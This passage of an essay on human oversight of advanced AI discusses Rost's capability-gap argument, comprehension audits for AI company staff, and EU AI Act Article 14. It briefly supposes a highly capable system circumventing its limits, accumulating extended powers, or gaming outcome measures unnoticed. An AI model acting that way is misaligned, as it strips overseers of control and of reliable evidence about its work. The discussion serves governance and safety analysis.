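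Rost concludes that these institutions work because the gap between expert and overseer is bounded. The argument's two main premises are that the checks all depend on overseers' ability to evaluate the institution for themselves, and that a radical capability gap would take that ability away. If both are true, checks that used to fail separately would fail together. For instance, if three checks each miss a quarter of abuses, about 1.6% of abuses escape all three when the checks fail independently (0.25³), but 25% escape when the checks always miss the same abuses.

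The premise about radical gaps is true largely by definition, because Rost uses "radical" to mean a gap that removes this ability to evaluate. The definition leaves open whether any real AI system creates such a gap.

The premise about checks is easier to dispute, since some limits do not require anyone to evaluate the expert's decisions. One of Rost's own examples is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. That limit applied whether or not anyone understood what the dictator did. Rost argues, however, that this arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage was limited and other Romans could punish him for breaking the rules. A much more capable system might circumvent its limits, or perform so well that legislators kept extending its powers, each time with democratic approval.

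A critic could also object that Rost takes the tests of legitimacy from democratic theory, so any system beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost responds that the tests give varied results for existing institutions and that the failures are informative because they expose an assumption political theorists had not needed to state.

### Whether results can justify authority

Rost thinks the strongest defence of giving an AI system authority is that good results justify it. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, a patient has reason to get well, and may do better by following a good doctor's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. She needs only evidence that the doctor's patients do well, not an understanding of pharmacology.

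Rost's main reply is that this leads to a regress. People need a measure to tell whether results are good, but judging whether the measure is adequate may take the same abilities they lack. Suppose a hospital treats 900 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 20% die. If it turns away the severely ill, its overall death rate falls from 2.9% to 1%, although nobody receives better care. An experienced doctor would notice this, but a much more capable system might improve its measured results in ways that no person would notice.

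Defenders of authority based on results can answer that the regress ends with outcomes people recognise without expertise, such as whether their relatives are alive. People can also test advice they do not understand. Suppose a government follows a system's health advice in 50 randomly chosen districts, continues as before in 50 others, and counts every death in both groups. A clear difference between the groups would be evidence about the advice, whatever the reasoning behind it. Turning away severely ill patients would not improve the result, because the count would include their deaths.

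This answer is convincing for decisions that people can repeat and whose effects soon become visible. It is much weaker for a single decision about a treaty, or for harm that takes 30 years to appear. Rost accepts a similar limit and suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess its results.

Even excellent results may not be enough to make authority legitimate. Rost cites David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of assuming that knowing better gives someone a right to rule. On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives dominates them, however kindly that person behaves. Someone who judges governments only by results will reply that this kind of freedom is not worth many avoidable deaths. More evidence about AI would not resolve that disagreement, because the two sides differ on what makes authority legitimate.

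### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to stop employees of AI companies from approving AI-written work they do not understand. Auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work and could halt it if those people did not understand it well enough.

Ideally, the auditors would be technically qualified outsiders with long-term access to the company's code, experiments and plans. They would choose a contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method or a completed experiment. The people who directed the work and accepted its results would answer for all of it, including whatever an AI system had done.

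The audit meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team would get too little notice to study for it. Its members could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They would have to explain the design, how the software behaves, why they made particular changes, what they found and how they analysed the results. No single person would have to know everything, but someone would have to understand each important aspect. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in general cannot yet do that.

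Auditors would grade the team's understanding rather than the quality of its work. In one of the proposal's fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure still passes because it understands what it left out. A team with minor gaps would get a conditional pass and a deadline for fixing them.

A failure would pause development of the contribution and the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release systems and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal. Failures would not count against individual employees, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

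Auditing everything would be impractical, so Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing a sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit. If auditors choose at random and failures are independent, the chance that one audit finds no failure is 1 − f, and the chance that *n* audits find none is (1 − f)^n. To have a probability *d* of finding at least one failure, they need

1 − (1 − f)^n ≥ d.

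Rearranging this gives (1 − f)^n ≤ 1 − d. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number:

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, a 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits, since ln(0.01)/ln(0.75) ≈ 16.01. If 5% would fail, it requires 90.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance of finding one | Chance that 17 audits find none |
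|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 17% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 42% |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 84% |

Seventeen passes would therefore be good evidence against a widespread loss of understanding but weak evidence that failures are rare. The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the number of audits needed at a 25% failure rate would rise from 17 to 35. Bodkin and colleagues suggest targeting some audits at work with warning signs, such as very little human review, and choosing others at random to track trends.

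The time required seems manageable for a large company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of employees' time, not counting preparation such as training the auditors and giving them access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, so 90 audits would take about 4,100 auditor hours, or eight full-time auditors working for three months.

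Nobody has tested the proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. They also warn that a pilot might be hard to interpret. If auditors found no gaps, the employees might understand their work well, or the audits might be bad at detecting ignorance. To help tell which, auditors could test some people on work they had not studied and see whether they failed.

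Licensing rules for nuclear operators set a precedent for testing people as well as machines, but scientists understand the principles of a reactor much better than the internal workings of a large AI model. A team could pass an audit and still be unable to predict what its model will do. Audits are better suited to detecting when people approve more work than they have examined. The prospect of an audit might also encourage people to check more carefully, as accountability did in experiments on automation bias.

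If AI systems began to produce valuable work that no employee could understand, strictly applied audits would stop all of it. Bodkin and colleagues accept this loss until someone can make a strong case that development is safe without human understanding. They think outside rules would be the best protection, because a company in close competition would have an obvious reason to lower the standard instead.

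### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is an existing legal requirement, although it does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of education and medicine. The company that provides a system must enable the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

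- understand its relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. As with Goldman's experts, the second check adds most when the second person does not simply defer to the first.

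The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices.

Critics doubt that the requirements will produce effective oversight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that Articles 14 (human oversight) and 4 (AI literacy) of the EU AI Act largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. An overseer may be competent when a company installs a system, but the system then improves while she loses practice. She may no longer know when to intervene, even if the law guarantees that she can.

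The duty on automation bias has a similar weakness, since being aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For example, a provider may explain the risk clearly while the organisation using the system gives each overseer 30 seconds per case.

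An overseer is also someone's agent, and whether the overseer actually checks the work can be a hidden action, meaning one the principal can't observe. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do work that included grading a model's answers. She also complains that nobody specifies who the overseer should be or how to enforce the rules.

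Compliance tests could range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A checklist might confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers have attended a course. An experiment could compare decisions made with and without the overseers. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, and the overseer corrects four of them but also reverses three correct decisions. Her seven interventions might look like active oversight, but they reduce the number of mistakes only from 10 to nine.

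### Regulators who depend on the firms they regulate

Regulators need technical expertise to run such experiments or judge a company's own, and much of that expertise is inside the companies they regulate. The World Economic Forum article reports that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models, has to draw much of its expertise from those companies. The article attributes this to the uneven distribution of competence in the field rather than to conspiracy.

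The regulator then faces its own novice–expert problem. Former employees of AI companies may know better than anyone where to look for faults. But if nearly all the available experts have worked for the same few companies, they may share assumptions that no one else is qualified to challenge. Asking ten of them could then give the regulator much less information than asking ten experts who had formed their views independently.

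Outside auditors can also depend on the companies they audit. An auditor that needs a company's fees, or its permission to keep examining its models, has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor. However, they note that few organisations have the expertise, and that most of those that do currently rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

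Even regulators with long experience of technical models have been cautious about AI. American banking regulators have published guidance since 2011 on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. When they revised it in 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents because these were "novel and rapidly evolving".
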